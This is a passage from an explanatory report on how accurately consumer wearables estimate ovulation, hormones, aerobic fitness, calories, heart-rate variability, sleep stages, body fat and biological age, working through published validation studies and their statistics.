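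Across the studies that Shi and colleagues pooled, wearables were 88% accurate, the same as electronic urine tests and well above calendars at 72%. Accuracy for the exact day of ovulation was only 56%, with an uncertainty range of 0 to 100%, but it reached 90% with a margin of two days either side. Accuracy was lower in women with irregular cycles. Shi and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as very low because of bias, inconsistency and imprecision in the studies. They also found signs that studies with good results may have been more likely to be published.

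### Natural Cycles: pregnancy as the test

Natural Cycles makes a stronger claim than Oura or Apple and has had to support it with a different kind of evidence. Its app uses temperature and period dates to tell a woman each day whether she can have unprotected sex without conceiving. The app can rely on the temperature rise after ovulation, but before then it has to predict when ovulation will happen, so it needs a safety margin.

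The FDA first allowed the company to market the app as a contraceptive in August 2018. No comparable app was on the market, so the agency reviewed it as a new type of device. The evidence came from 15,570 women who had used the app for an average of eight months. The failure rate was 6.5% a year with typical use, which includes couples who had unprotected sex on days that the app had marked as fertile. It was 1.8% with perfect use, meaning that users always followed the instructions.

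Contraceptive users need these failure rates because an average error in days doesn't show their risk of pregnancy. A two-day error may be harmless if the app has left a wide margin, but may cause a pregnancy if it has not. The women in the 2018 data took their temperature with a thermometer on waking, but the company now also sells wearables for the same app. *Natural Cycles NC Band 2 takes on the Fitbit Air* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes a wristband that records temperature and heart rate overnight, and Natural Cycles (2026) launched a ring on the same day in November. The older failure rates would apply to these wearables only if their temperature readings were as useful as the thermometer's.

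### Clair's claim to track four hormones

Clair Health, a start-up founded by two Stanford graduates, claims to do much more than date ovulation. It says its wristband tracks oestrogen, progesterone, LH and FSH using ten sensors and no blood or urine, and calls it the first continuous, non-invasive hormone monitor for women. Athletech News reported that the company sold out its first 5,000 units six months before release.

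Wearable Technologies' *How Does this Femtech Wearable Track Hormone?* gives the company's account of the method. Progesterone raises temperature by 0.3 to 0.5 °C and resting heart rate by about 3.5 beats a minute, lowers heart-rate variability by about 12%, and makes the body retain fluid, which an electrical sensor can detect. Oestrogen relaxes the blood vessels, which changes the shape of the pulse wave. The wristband combines more than 130 such indicators, and an AI model trained on hormone tests matches the combinations to hormonal states.

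Most of this is plausible, although some of the effects are larger than those in other research. The 2.5% rise in heart rate that Shi and colleagues cite would be 1.5 beats a minute for a woman with a resting rate of 60. The account also includes no bodily effect of LH or FSH that the sensors could detect. A model could still use the effects of oestrogen before the LH surge, or of progesterone after it, to estimate when the surge happened, but it would be filling in the LH level from typical cycles.

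Clair argues that ordinary tests are indirect too, because urine tests for oestrogen and progesterone detect the substances that the liver turns them into, and blood tests detect hormones through a chemical reaction. This is true, but those substances come from the hormone itself, while a fever or a heavy duvet can also warm the wrist. The common home ovulation strip binds LH directly. *Women's Health Wearables*, a 2026 review, advises treating skin temperature as a proxy for progesterone activity, not a direct measure of it.

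The company's main evidence is a prototype test in more than 40 women over 127 cycles. The company reports 94.1% accuracy in identifying the cycle phase and 87% sensitivity for LH surges. Sources differ on the reference standard. Lazarus (2026), in *A 21-year-old Stanford grad just raised $11 million*, says the phase result came from comparison with daily urine samples, while the account in Wearable Technologies mentions both blood and urine panels.

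Clair planned to start shipping in November 2026, but by early December there was no public report that it had done so, and no peer-reviewed study of the device. The Next Web's *A 21-year-old Stanford grad just raised $11.6M* had noted the lack of peer-reviewed results in June. ThePrint's *No more tests, a bracelet-like device aims to track women's hormones real-time* (2026) describes plans for an independent study linked to Stanford that may fill this gap, with about 150 women wearing the device for three months from late May. Femtech Insider's *Clair Health Partners With Mayo Clinic Platform_Accelerate To Validate Hormone Platform* (2026) adds that the company will run further studies of three to nine months, partly to validate phase classification and ovulation prediction, which are already central to its marketing.

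### What a calendar would score

A calendar can also name the phase, so 94.1% needs a baseline. Thigpen and colleagues' data make it possible to estimate one. If a method places ovulation three days late, it puts three days of that cycle in the wrong phase. The calendar's average error was 3.44 days and the average cycle lasted 29.1 days, so it would misplace

3.44 ÷ 29.1 ≈ 12% of days

and get the other 88% right. The Oura Ring's error of 1.26 days works out at about 96% right.

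The score also depends on the number of phases. If three days around ovulation count as a separate phase, a wrong ovulation date causes errors at both ends of that phase. The second row of the table shows the estimated effect, based on the spread of errors that Thigpen and colleagues report.

| Phases to identify | Calendar | Oura Ring |
|---|---|---|
| Before or after ovulation | 88% | 96% |
| Before, during (3 days) or after ovulation | about 81% | about 91% |

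Clair doesn't say how many phases its 94.1% figure covers. If it covers two, the result would be six percentage points better than a calendar and slightly worse than a ring that uses only temperature. If it covers three, the result would be better than both. Small differences mean little because the studies involved different women and different tests, but a buyer who assumes that guesswork would score 50% or 25% will greatly overestimate how good the result is.

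Clair's advantage should be greatest in irregular cycles, where calendar predictions do badly. Wareable reports that the company wants to help women who have irregular cycles or polycystic ovary syndrome (a hormonal disorder that often disrupts ovulation), or who are approaching menopause. Clair's accuracy was 84.3% in irregular cycles and 95.2% in regular ones. The calendar's error of 6.63 days for irregular cycles would mean about 77% accuracy on the two-phase measure, if the cycles were of average length.

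The irregular group also seems to have been very small. The two figures average out to 94.1% only if about a tenth of the data came from irregular cycles, or roughly 13 cycles if each provided the same amount. That is too few to show how well the device works for women with irregular cycles, who have the most reason to buy it.

### Sensitivity without false alarms

The 87% sensitivity for LH surges is even harder to interpret because the company gives no false-alarm rate, and a wristband that signalled a surge every day would have 100% sensitivity.

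Suppose each cycle has 29 days and a surge on one of them. Over 100 cycles, a device with 87% sensitivity would signal 87 real surges. The number of false alerts depends on how often it goes off on the other 2,800 days:

| Other days with a false alert | False alerts in 100 cycles | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28 | 76% |
| 5% | 140 | 38% |
| 10% | 280 | 24% |

All three devices could advertise 87% sensitivity, but a couple trying to conceive could use the first to plan and would soon learn to ignore the third.

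The figure also depends on how many days of error are allowed. Oura's ring dated 68% of ovulations to within one day and 95% to within three. Timing matters especially for Clair, which Wearable Technologies' *Clair Develops Continuous Hormone-Tracking Wearable* describes as sending notifications before the fertile window opens. An alert based on the temperature rise would usually come too late for that.

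### A phase is not a concentration

Even perfect phase detection would not show that a wristband can measure hormones. Progesterone rises and falls in the same pattern in American and Nepali women, but the American women's levels are about three times as high. So two women on the same day of the luteal phase can have very different amounts of progesterone in their blood.

An app that detects only the phase of the cycle can still produce a convincing hormone chart. As an invented example, suppose progesterone averages 0.5 ng/mL (nanograms per millilitre) before ovulation and 10 afterwards, with a standard deviation of 5 in the luteal phase. An app that showed every woman 0.5 in the first half of her cycle and 10 in the second would have a correlation of about 0.8 with women's blood tests, but it could not tell a woman with a luteal level of 5 from one with 15. The retina model had the same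 weakness with testosterone, because it had mostly learned to tell men from women.

A fair test would compare the estimates with blood levels among women at the same point in the luteal phase. Temperature alone would probably do poorly on that test. Shpaichler and colleagues report a strong correlation between temperature and a breakdown product of progesterone in urine, but temperature stopped rising once that product reached a certain level. Temperature might therefore help identify low progesterone, but could not distinguish an adequate level from a high one. Clair would have to use its other sensors to make that distinction, and the company has not published how far its estimates of any of the four hormones differ from measured concentrations.

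The difference matters for the uses Clair proposes. Its co-founder, Abhinav Agarwal, told ThePrint that the device could reduce clinic visits during in-vitro fertilisation, when doctors often use repeated blood tests to time procedures. The company also hopes to help adjust hormone replacement therapy. Both uses would require hormone levels, and in a woman taking hormones these may not follow the usual pattern from which a model could guess them. Clair plans to offer quantitative hormone reports only in a second version, for which it will seek FDA clearance.

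Sports scientists have had a similar argument about their own studies, in which women are often assigned to a cycle phase without hormone testing. Elliott-Sale and colleagues call assumed and estimated phases guesses and urge journals to require direct measurement.

### Sensors that bind the hormone

Some researchers are trying to measure hormones in sweat. A group at the California Institute of Technology has built a skin sensor for oestradiol, the main form of oestrogen. The sensor uses a short strand of DNA that binds oestradiol. When oestradiol attaches, it displaces a second, tagged strand, which moves to an electrode and changes the current. More oestradiol produces a larger change, so the signal depends on the amount of hormone rather than the body's response to it.

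Sweat sensors have their own sources of error. Sweat contains very little hormone, and the amount can vary with how fast a person sweats, so the sensor has to correct for sweat rate before anyone can relate its reading to blood levels. But researchers can test the sensor by adding known amounts of oestradiol to a sample, and they can't do the same for a wristband that reads pulse and temperature. According to ThePrint, sweat sensors are still largely limited to oestradiol and are not widely available to buy. Agarwal objects that measuring one hormone provides too little information. That is a fair criticism of a fertility monitor, but a doctor may still find a measurement of one hormone more useful than inferred levels of four.

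The Technion, an Israeli university, hopes to develop a sensor for gases that the skin gives off. Its pitch, *Continuous Hormonal Monitoring Through Skin Volatiles*, describes this as direct biochemical monitoring, but the gases only correlate with hormone levels, so the sensor would need much the same validation as Clair.

### Stress scores and cortisol

A watch's "stress" score usually comes from heart-rate variability, sometimes with skin conductance. Both respond within seconds to the nerves that control the heart and sweat glands. Many people take the score as a reading of cortisol, often called the stress hormone, but cortisol comes from the adrenal glands after a chain of hormonal signals and typically peaks 20 to 30 minutes after a stressful event begins. It also follows a strong daily rhythm, rising around waking and falling towards night.

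A stress score and cortisol can therefore easily diverge. Cortisol is normally high on a calm morning, when a stress score may be low, and a brief fright can change heart rhythm long before it changes cortisol. A company claiming a link would need to collect saliva or blood samples several times a day, allow for the delay in cortisol's response, and compare readings from the same time of day. Otherwise, any signal that falls between morning and night would appear to track cortisol. Without such a comparison, a high stress score is evidence of a change in heart rhythm or sweating, but is only weak evidence about cortisol.

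## Laboratory comparisons: aerobic fitness, calories, sleep and body fat

Laboratories have instruments for most of what fitness trackers estimate, so tests of these products can be stricter than the ovulation studies, in which women ran the reference test themselves at home. A volunteer wears the product while the instrument runs, and researchers subtract one reading from the other. A mask that analyses the breath measures VO2max and energy use, and chest electrodes record the heart's rhythm. The reference for sleep is polysomnography, which records brain waves, eye movements and muscle activity through the night. The reference for body fat is usually DXA, a scan with two weak X-ray beams of different energies.

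The watch and mask-test readings of VO2max usually come from different days, because the watch needs an outdoor workout and the mask test takes place on a treadmill.

The laboratory treadmill test also has measurement error. In *Assessment of Peak Oxygen Uptake with a Smartwatch*, Düking, Van Hooren and Sperlich (2022) tested 23 recreational runners twice, 7 to 10 days apart, and the runners' average peak oxygen uptake rose from 47.5 to 49.7. The researchers estimated the typical error of one test at about 2 units, so a watch can't be expected to agree with the laboratory much more closely than that.

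### Aerobic fitness

Garmin's watches, like Apple's, estimate VO2max from the wearer's heart rate at a given speed. Garmin asks for an outdoor run of at least 10 minutes, including several minutes above 70% of maximum heart rate. Polar also offers a resting test, in which the wearer lies still for about five minutes. The software then combines resting heart rate and heart-rate variability with age, sex, height, weight and self-reported activity level.

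The table gives results from four recent studies. Lambe, Schumann and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of VO2 max Estimates From Apple Watch Series 10*, tested healthy young adults. Engel, Masur and colleagues (2025), in *Validity of V̇O2max estimates from the forerunner 245 smartwatch*, tested endurance athletes. *The accuracy of VO2 max, heart rate and energy expenditure measurements* (2026) covers Google's Pixel Watch 3. Neudorfer, Ötzlinger and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of the Polar Fitness Test for Estimation of Maximal Oxygen Consumption*, tested the resting method on people with an average age of 57, ten of whom had heart disease.

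| Device | People | Average error | Limits of agreement | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Watch Series 10 | 35 | −6.25 | −18.2 to 5.7 | 13% |
| Garmin Forerunner 245, second run | 35 | −4.05 | −12.0 to 3.9 | 7% |
| Google Pixel Watch 3 | 26 | −0.53 | −12.6 to 11.5 | 9% |
| Polar, at rest | 24 | −1.0 | −12.4 to 10.4 | 14% |

A negative average means the watch read too low. Apple's figure is close to the 6.07 found for earlier models in 2025, but the same University College Dublin team ran both studies, and most volunteers in both were unusually fit.

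The Pixel Watch has a much smaller average error than the Apple Watch, but its limits of agreement are just as wide, at 24 units. The smaller average error makes a difference when researchers sort people into percentile bands for their age and sex. The Apple Watch put 5 of 35 people in the right band and missed by two or more bands for 18. The Pixel Watch put 8 of 26 in the right band and missed by two or more for only 4, though most of its users would still see the wrong band.

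*Validity of Estimating the Maximal Oxygen Consumption by Consumer Wearables* (2022), a meta-analysis by the INTERLIVE research network, concluded that estimates made during exercise work well for populations but still have too much error for individuals. Engel and colleagues quote its pooled limits of agreement as −9.92 to 9.74, while Jamieson and colleagues give ±17. The narrower range is probably correct, because *Investigating the accuracy of Apple Watch VO2 max measurements* also gives it.

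Doctors also often have to estimate VO2max, because many patients cannot exercise to exhaustion. Lambe and colleagues put the limits for traditional predictions from lighter exercise at about ±11. Neudorfer and colleagues tested five formulas based on a six-minute walk, and the best had limits of ±9.7. A watch is therefore roughly as accurate as the methods it might replace, and some researchers find that acceptable. *Accuracy of wearables for determining the maximal oxygen uptake and lactate threshold* (2025), a systematic review, calls a 10-to-15-minute run with a Garmin a good option for athletes. *Validation of Aerobic Capacity (VO2max) and Pulse Oximetry in Wearable Technology* (2025) found acceptable accuracy for another Garmin model in 19 people, some of them sedentary.

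### Pull towards the average

The Garmin watch's error varied with the wearer's fitness. When Düking and colleagues grouped their runners by laboratory result, the watch read about 7% too high for those at 45 or below and about 6% too low for those at 55 or above. Its readings also varied less than the laboratory results, with a standard deviation of 4.6 compared with 7.0. Engel and colleagues later tested the same model on fitter people. After two runs, it read 1.4 units too low for athletes below about 60 and 6.3 units too low for those above.

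A model trained to minimise its average error will do this whenever its signal is weak. If heart rate carried no information about fitness, the model's best strategy would be to give everyone the average for their age and sex. If heart rate revealed fitness perfectly, the model could ignore the average. Real signals fall in between, and so do the best estimates. For a simple well-calibrated model, the reading to expect is

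average + *r*² × (true value − average)

where *r* is the correlation between the estimates and the true values. A correlation of 0.7 sounds strong, but *r*² is then 0.49, so the reading shows only about half of a person's distance from the average.

Results from an older Apple Watch, the Series 7, give a rough idea of how much a real product can understate differences in fitness between people. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Smartwatch-Based Estimation of Maximum Oxygen Uptake* (2024), 19 people scored between 32 and 64 in the laboratory but only between 29 and 52 on the watch. The published standard deviations imply that a 10-unit difference between two people in the laboratory became about 4 units on the watch.

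Suppose two men of 45 belong to a group with an average VO2max of 40. Paul races triathlons and has a true value of 55. Mark gets out of breath on the stairs and has a true value of 25. A watch that shows four-tenths of the distance from the average would give them

Paul: 40 + 0.4 × 15 = 46

Mark: 40 − 0.4 × 15 = 34

Paul would conclude that years of training had made him only slightly fitter than other men, and might train harder than he should. Mark's mistake would be more serious, because he would see a figure a little below average and think he had no particular problem. A reading of 34 might also keep him out of the lowest fifth for his age, and an Apple Watch would then not send him its low-fitness alert. Lambe and colleagues cite an 11% lower risk of death for each additional 3.5 units of VO2max. At that rate, the 9 units the watch adds would make Mark's risk look about a quarter lower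 than it is.

Chance variation in the treadmill tests can explain little of the difference in Düking and colleagues' study, because they averaged two tests and the two agreed closely. Such variation can contribute to this pattern because the people with the highest treadmill results include some who did unusually well that day, and a second measurement of any kind would tend to be lower.

Some watches give readings that are more spread out than the laboratory's. In *Validity of Wrist-Worn Activity Trackers for Estimating VO2max and Energy Expenditure* (2019), a Garmin's readings had a smaller standard deviation than the laboratory's (6.5 compared with 8.1), but a Polar's had a larger one (10.5). The Apple Watch Series 10 readings were also more spread out than the laboratory's, and sex seems to be part of the reason. Men averaged 10.5 units higher than women on the watch, but only 5.8 higher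 on the treadmill test. The watch's model could still have pulled each woman's reading towards the average for women. Because 16 of the 18 women were in the fittest fifth for their age and sex, this would have lowered most of their readings and widened the gap with men. With only 35 people, Lambe and colleagues could not separate the effect of sex from that of fitness.

### Calories

The breath mask comes close to measuring energy use directly, because the body burns about 5 kilocalories for each litre of oxygen it consumes. To measure energy use in daily life, researchers use doubly labelled water, a drink containing harmless heavy isotopes. They calculate how much carbon dioxide the person has produced from the rate at which the isotopes leave the body.

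A watch cannot measure the oxygen a user consumes or the carbon dioxide they breathe out, so it estimates calories burned from arm movement, heart rate and personal details. *Advancement in wrist worn physical activity trackers* (2026) describes this as the hardest quantity for a wrist device to get right. The arm may hardly move on a bicycle, and heat or coffee can raise heart rate.

*Can consumer wearables support outpatient health monitoring* (2026) brings together 14 reviews covering 37 devices. Most of the reviews rated accuracy as low or variable. One found that the Apple Watch's mean absolute error ranged from 14% to 211%, with the largest errors during walking and the smallest during cycling. It also found that the watch overestimated energy use in women and underestimated it in men. An early Fitbit underestimated energy use during cycling and laundry but overestimated it during grocery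 carrying, so no single correction would have fixed its estimates.

*Keeping Pace with Wearables* (2024) covers 218 studies with 7,734 participants. It reports that Fitbit devices underestimated energy use by about 3 kilocalories a minute on average, with limits of agreement from −13 to +7. If the error stayed constant over a 30-minute workout, the total could be anywhere from 390 kilocalories too low to 210 too high, so someone who ate to match the reading could be off by a small meal.

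### Heart-rate variability

Heart-rate variability, which goes into most readiness and recovery scores, is much harder to measure than heart rate. Wearables usually report the root mean square of successive differences. Suppose four intervals between beats last 1,000, 1,040, 990 and 1,030 milliseconds. Successive intervals differ by 40, −50 and 40, and the variability is

√[(40² + 50² + 40²) ÷ 3] ≈ 44 milliseconds

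If the sensor places the middle beat 30 milliseconds late, the second interval becomes 1,070 milliseconds and the third 960. The heart rate stays at 59 beats a minute, but the variability jumps to 85. Over a whole night, one misplaced beat hardly matters, but frequent small timing errors do.

In *Validation of nocturnal resting heart rate and heart rate variability* (Dial, Hollander and colleagues, 2025), 13 healthy adults slept at home wearing an ECG chest strap and several consumer devices, for 536 nights in all. The four devices that could be compared on resting heart rate were within 2 beats a minute of the ECG on average. For heart rate variability, the mean absolute error was 6% for the Oura Gen 4 ring, 7% for the Gen 3, 8% for WHOOP 4.0, 11% for a Garmin watch and 16% for a Polar. WHOOP's limits of agreement for variability were −12.5 to 10.9 milliseconds.

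Variability differs so much between people that a device can rank them correctly and still be poor at tracking one person's changes from night to night. Dial and colleagues therefore also expressed each night as a distance from the wearer's own average. The typical error was about a quarter of that person's standard deviation for the two rings, a third for WHOOP and a half for Garmin. A Garmin wearer could reasonably notice a very unusual night but might read too much into an ordinary dip.

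In *Accurate comparison of wearables requires contextual equivalence*, two WHOOP employees, Grosicki and Presby (2025), object to the comparison. They point out that WHOOP weights its figure towards the last period of deep sleep, while Dial and colleagues compared it with an average for the whole night, so some of the apparent error may be a difference of definition. They also cite an earlier study of 53 people in which outside researchers had WHOOP's data for every 30 seconds and found almost perfect agreement with an ECG. That is good evidence for the sensor, but users see only the weighted figure and can't compare it directly with a friend's Oura reading.

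A device can also give consistent but inaccurate readings. In *Pulse vs. R-R Interval*, Casanova-Lizón, Sarabia and colleagues (2026) found that a Garmin wrist sensor gave very similar heart rate variability readings when they repeated the test in the same session. But its limits of agreement with an ECG were wide, and its bias changed with the level of variability.

### Sleep stages

Technicians divide a polysomnography recording into 30-second windows and label each one as awake, light sleep, deep sleep or REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams. Wearables have to identify these stages without measuring brain waves. *Wearable Technologies to Improve Physical Activity, Sedentary Breaks, Training, Sleep, and Safety* (2026) explains that they rely on movement, which decreases in sleep and mostly stops in REM, and on changes in pulse rate and its variability.

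Wearables are good at recognising sleep but worse at recognising wakefulness, because a person lying awake and still resembles a sleeper. According to *Smart Ring in Clinical Medicine* (2025), the Oura Gen 3 correctly labelled about 94% of sleeping windows and 74% of waking ones. If those rates held for everyone, the ring would record about 7 hours 10 minutes of sleep for a person who slept 7½ hours out of 8 in bed. For an insomniac who slept 4 hours out of 8, it would record about 4 hours 50 minutes, a larger error that overstates how long they slept.

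Studies of sleep stages often use Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. *A performance validation of six commercial wrist-worn wearable sleep-tracking devices* (2025) gives these results:

| Device | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Apple Watch Series 8 | 0.53 |
| Fitbit Sense | 0.42 |
| Fitbit Charge 5 | 0.41 |
| WHOOP 4.0 | 0.37 |
| Withings Scanwatch | 0.22 |
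| Garmin Vivosmart 4 | 0.21 |

Two human scorers typically reach about 0.75, so even the reference is uncertain. The ranking of devices also varies between studies. In a 2023 study of 75 people that Jamieson and colleagues describe, the same Apple model scored between 0.2 and 0.4, below watches from Google, Samsung and Fitbit.

*Beyond the Sleep Lab* (2025) reports that wearables tend to overestimate light sleep and underestimate deep and REM sleep, and that many miss brief awakenings. Light sleep takes up about half of a typical night, so it is the safest guess when the signal is unclear. An app that labelled every window as light sleep would be right about 50% of the time. *Smart Ring in Clinical Medicine* reports that the Oura Gen 3 classifies sleep stages with 53% accuracy.

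### Body fat from photographs

Apps that estimate body fat need pictures of the whole body. *Prediction of total and regional body composition from 3D body shape* (2024) used front, back and side views from a phone. In *Smartphone three-dimensional imaging for body composition assessment using non-rigid avatar reconstruction*, Tinsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) tested an app on 131 people. Its software turns the pictures into a three-dimensional avatar and measures it, and an equation converts the measurements into a body-fat percentage.

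How accurate a body-fat app appears depends partly on the reference method. *Assessing body composition via a smartphone computer vision application* (Sisohor, Ambegaonkar and colleagues, 2026) compared an app with the BODPOD, a sealed chamber that measures the body's volume from the air it displaces, and with InBody, which passes a weak electric current through the body. The app's results were highly repeatable, but their agreement with the two machines differed. Neither machine measures fat directly. The BODPOD gives the body's density, and converting that to fat requires an assumption about the density of everything else in the body, so someone with unusually dense bones will look leaner than they are.

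Repeatability is weak evidence of accuracy here. Two photos taken minutes apart show the same outline, so the equation will return the same answer even if it is wrong for that body. A muscular man will tend to get the body-fat percentage typical of other men with his shape. The errors can be large even with dedicated equipment. If a device had no bias and limits of agreement as wide as those in the optical-scan study (about 9 percentage points either way), a man with 20% body fat could get a result anywhere from about 11% to 29%.

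### Who gets tested, and on which software

The volunteers in the Apple Watch Series 10 study had an average age of 23, and 25 of the 35 were in the fittest fifth for their age and sex. Recruiting more widely would only partly solve this, because the reference test requires people to exercise to exhaustion. Neudorfer and colleagues excluded 8 of their 32 participants for not meeting the criteria. Lambe and colleagues lost four people who had not worn the watch or exercised enough to get a reading. Inactive people have the most to gain from a fitness warning, but they are the most likely to drop out of studies like these. Sleep research has a similar gap. Guo, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Validity and clinical utility of a wrist-worn device against polysomnography*, tested a Huawei watch on sleep-clinic patients because few earlier studies had done so.

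The exercise in these studies is often more controlled than everyday activity. Chase, Liddell and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of the Apple Watch Series 9 for Measures of Energy Expenditure*, used a 10-minute treadmill session with 30 young, healthy people. Ferreira, Inoue and colleagues (2026), in *Validity of Galaxy Watch for Estimating Energy Expenditure During Intermittent Running*, studied 148 people, but all were healthy and the activity was controlled running. Engel and colleagues entered each athlete's laboratory-measured maximum heart rate into the Garmin and used a chest strap, which probably made the watch more accurate than it would be for most buyers.

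A device's software can change between testing and publication. Lambe and colleagues, for example, finished collecting data in January 2025 and published in April 2026. Engel and colleagues found that the Garmin became more accurate after a second run, but Düking and colleagues had found no such improvement in the same model. An unannounced software update might explain the difference, but outsiders cannot check this.

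Companies also influence the evidence through funding and access to data. The Oura, Tempdrop and Huawei ovulation studies all had company authors, whereas the US Air Force's research laboratory paid for the work by Dial and colleagues. A study involving a company can still be right, but companies may be slower to publish unfavourable results. In the WHOOP dispute, the fairest comparison needed detailed data that only WHOOP could supply.

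### Detecting a real change

Defenders of wearables reply that a trend within one person can be useful even if each reading is wrong. Lambe and colleagues make this point about traditional fitness predictions, which doctors value more for their repeatability than their accuracy. Engel and colleagues found the Garmin repeatable, with almost identical estimates from two runs two or three days apart.

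It is less clear how large a change has to be before a user should believe it. Düking and colleagues suggest at least 2 units for a runner at 50 and 3.5 for one above 60. But they based these thresholds on the watch's average error against the laboratory, not on how much its readings vary when fitness stays the same. Even treadmill tests need a larger threshold, because with a typical error of 2 units per test, two results for an unchanged person could differ by more than 5 by chance.

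A steady estimate may also miss a real change in fitness. Esco, Snarr and colleagues (2014), in *Tracking Changes in Maximal Oxygen Consumption with the Heart Rate Index*, followed 15 female soccer players through eight weeks of endurance training. Their measured VO2max rose from 43.2 to 46.2, but an estimate based on the ratio of maximum to resting heart rate did not change significantly. For a person with a maximum of 190, that formula's estimate would rise by 2.3 units if her resting rate fell from 60 to 58, which could easily happen without any change in fitness. Watches use more data, but Lambe and colleagues knew of no independent test of the Apple Watch's reliability over time. The study of 48 adults with congenital heart disease is more encouraging, since changes in the watch's estimate followed changes in the laboratory measurement.

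The largest test of this kind used a research model instead of a consumer watch. In *Longitudinal cardio-respiratory fitness prediction through wearables in free-living environments* (2022), Spathis, Perez-Pozuelo and colleagues trained the model on data from thousands of British adults who had worn sensors in daily life. They then applied it to 2,042 people who had taken two submaximal exercise tests about seven years apart. The model's fitness estimates correlated 0.82 with the first test and 0.84 with the second, but the estimated changes in fitness correlated only 0.57 with the measured changes.

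Much of the model's success came from traits that change slowly. In simpler versions, age, sex, height and weight alone gave a correlation of 0.60, adding resting heart rate raised it to 0.78, and the remaining sensor data raised it only to 0.81. The full model could detect some real changes, but it tended to underestimate declines, so a user whose fitness was falling might be wrongly reassured that it was stable.

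## Large cohort studies: biological age from faces and pulse signals

Researchers can check a watch's fitness estimate against a treadmill test, but no such test exists for biological age. Instead, they collect photos or pulse recordings from thousands of people and look at whether those who seem older than their years have more illness or die sooner. Several large studies have found that they do, but a pattern across thousands of people is weak evidence about any one of them.

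### How an ageing clock works

An ageing clock is a model that predicts calendar age from a signal such as a photo. Its developers train it on people they presume to be healthy, then apply it to others. If it predicts 52 for a woman of 47, they take the difference of +5 years, called the age gap, as a sign that she is ageing faster than normal.

These models are trained to minimise the gap between predicted and actual age, which makes that gap a difficult measure of ageing to interpret. A perfect predictor would return 47 for every 47-year-old woman, whether she was an athlete or dying, and would reveal nothing about ageing. The gap exists only because the model makes errors, and developers hope that some of those errors reflect the state of the body.

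In an invented example, real differences in ageing have a standard deviation of 3 years, and errors from other sources, such as bad light or a crude model, have a standard deviation of 5 years. The gaps between predicted and chronological age then have a standard deviation of √(3² + 5²) ≈ 5.8 years, and real ageing accounts for 9 ÷ 34, or 26%, of their variance. For a person with a gap of +8 years, the best estimate of real extra ageing is only about 2 years.

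Photos of the same face from two angles give some idea of how much of the gap between predicted and actual age reflects something other than biological ageing. Bárdos-Deák, Király and Kerepesi (2026), in *Improving Face Age Prediction by Using Multiple-Angle Photos*, trained models to predict age from front and side mugshots of about 50,000 Illinois prisoners. Both predicted age well, with mean absolute errors of 3.1 and 3.7 years. But the age gaps from the two views correlated at only 0.48, and at 0.28 in a separate group of 130 people. A person has only one biological age at a time, so half or more of the variation in the gaps seems to be specific to one view. Some of that variation could still be real ageing that shows only from the front or the side, and some of the variation the views share could come from the camera and lighting.

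Clocks also tend to pull predictions towards the average age of the people in their training data, much as the Garmin watch pulled fitness readings towards average fitness. *Benchmarking Open-Source PPG Foundation Models for Biological Age Prediction* (Brag, 2026) tested pulse-based models on 906 surgical patients with an average age of 61. The best model had an average error of 5.6 years for patients in their fifties but 15.7 years for those between 20 and 40. It overestimated the ages of young patients and underestimated those of old patients. Researchers can correct for this pattern, but an app that did not would make the same errors with its users.

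### FaceAge and cancer survival

FaceAge is the best-known model for estimating biological age from photos of faces. Bontempi and colleagues at Mass General Brigham published it in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025, and Neuroscience News' *AI Tool Reads Faces to Predict Health, Aging, and Cancer Outcomes* reproduces the abstract. The researchers trained the model on photos of 58,851 people aged 60 or over, whom they had to presume were healthy. Nearly all the photos came from a collection of celebrity pictures. They then applied the model to routine photos of 6,196 cancer patients in the Netherlands and the United States. The patients looked 4.79 years older for their age than a reference group of 535 people without cancer.

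Among 4,906 patients with various cancers, each additional decade of face age was associated with a 15% higher risk of death, after adjustment for calendar age and other factors. The increase was also 15% in a group with chest cancers and 12% in a group receiving palliative treatment.

These results do not mean that a patient who looks ten years older has the body of someone ten years older. Under WHOOP's formula for turning risk into years, a 15% higher risk converts to 10 × ln(1.15) ≈ 1.4 years. The conversion is rough, because the formula assumes that risk rises with age as it does in the general population, and a serious cancer can matter much more than age. Still, a year of face age is clearly not equivalent to a year of life. The conversion differs for other clocks. *Functional, molecular, and digital measurements of biological age*, a 2026 review, describes a brain-scan clock tested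 on 669 older adults, in which each extra year of brain age went with a 6% higher risk of death, or about 0.6 of a calendar year by the same formula.

Bontempi and colleagues also tested whether FaceAge could help doctors. Ten clinicians and researchers looked at photos of 100 patients receiving palliative radiotherapy and predicted who would survive in the short term. Adding the FaceAge result to the other information raised the area under the curve, which is the probability of correctly ranking a patient who survived above one who did not, from 0.74 to 0.80. The press release calls the unaided predictions only slightly better than a coin flip, which seems too harsh because chance would give 0.50. The gain is useful in a setting where a patient's appearance already influences treatment, but an exercise with photographs could not show whether patients would receive better care.

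Two follow-up studies appeared in 2026. Mass General Brigham's *AI Tool that Estimates Biological Age from Face Photos* describes one of more than 24,500 cancer patients over 60, in which those who looked at least ten years older than their age had significantly worse survival. The other study measured how fast nearly 2,300 patients' faces aged between two courses of radiotherapy. The typical face aged about 40% faster than the calendar. The ASCO Post's *Tracking Biological Age Changes Gives Insights Into Cancer Prognosis* gives the link between faster facial ageing and death:

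| Time between photos | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days to 1 year | 1.25 | 1.03–1.51 |
| 1 to 2 years | 1.37 | 1.00–1.86 |
| 2 to 4 years | 1.65 | 1.22–2.22 |

Photo noise may explain why the link was strongest over long intervals. If different lighting adds three years to the age estimated from the second photo, the face appears to age an extra year per year when the photos are three years apart, but an extra 36 years per year when they are 30 days apart.

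The medical reference service epocrates notes that the researchers lacked detailed data on how each patient's disease progressed and how toxic the treatment was. A rapidly ageing face may therefore reflect a growing tumour or harsh treatment, which the patient's doctors would probably already know about.

### Apple's pulse clock

The pulse also changes with age. As arteries stiffen, the pressure wave from each heartbeat travels faster, which alters the shape of the PPG signal. Miller and colleagues at Apple used this change in shape to build an ageing clock, which they published in *Nature Communications* in 2025.

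According to the European Society of Cardiology's *Mind the age gap with your smartwatch*, the study had 213,593 participants and about 150 million participant-days of recordings. Miller and colleagues trained the model on the roughly 5% of participants who reported good health and healthy habits, using only 60-second recordings made at rest, and tested it on the others. Brag gives its mean absolute error as 2.43 years, compared with 6.1 years for a version that used only heart rate and heart rate variability, so much of the information evidently comes from the shape of the pulse wave.

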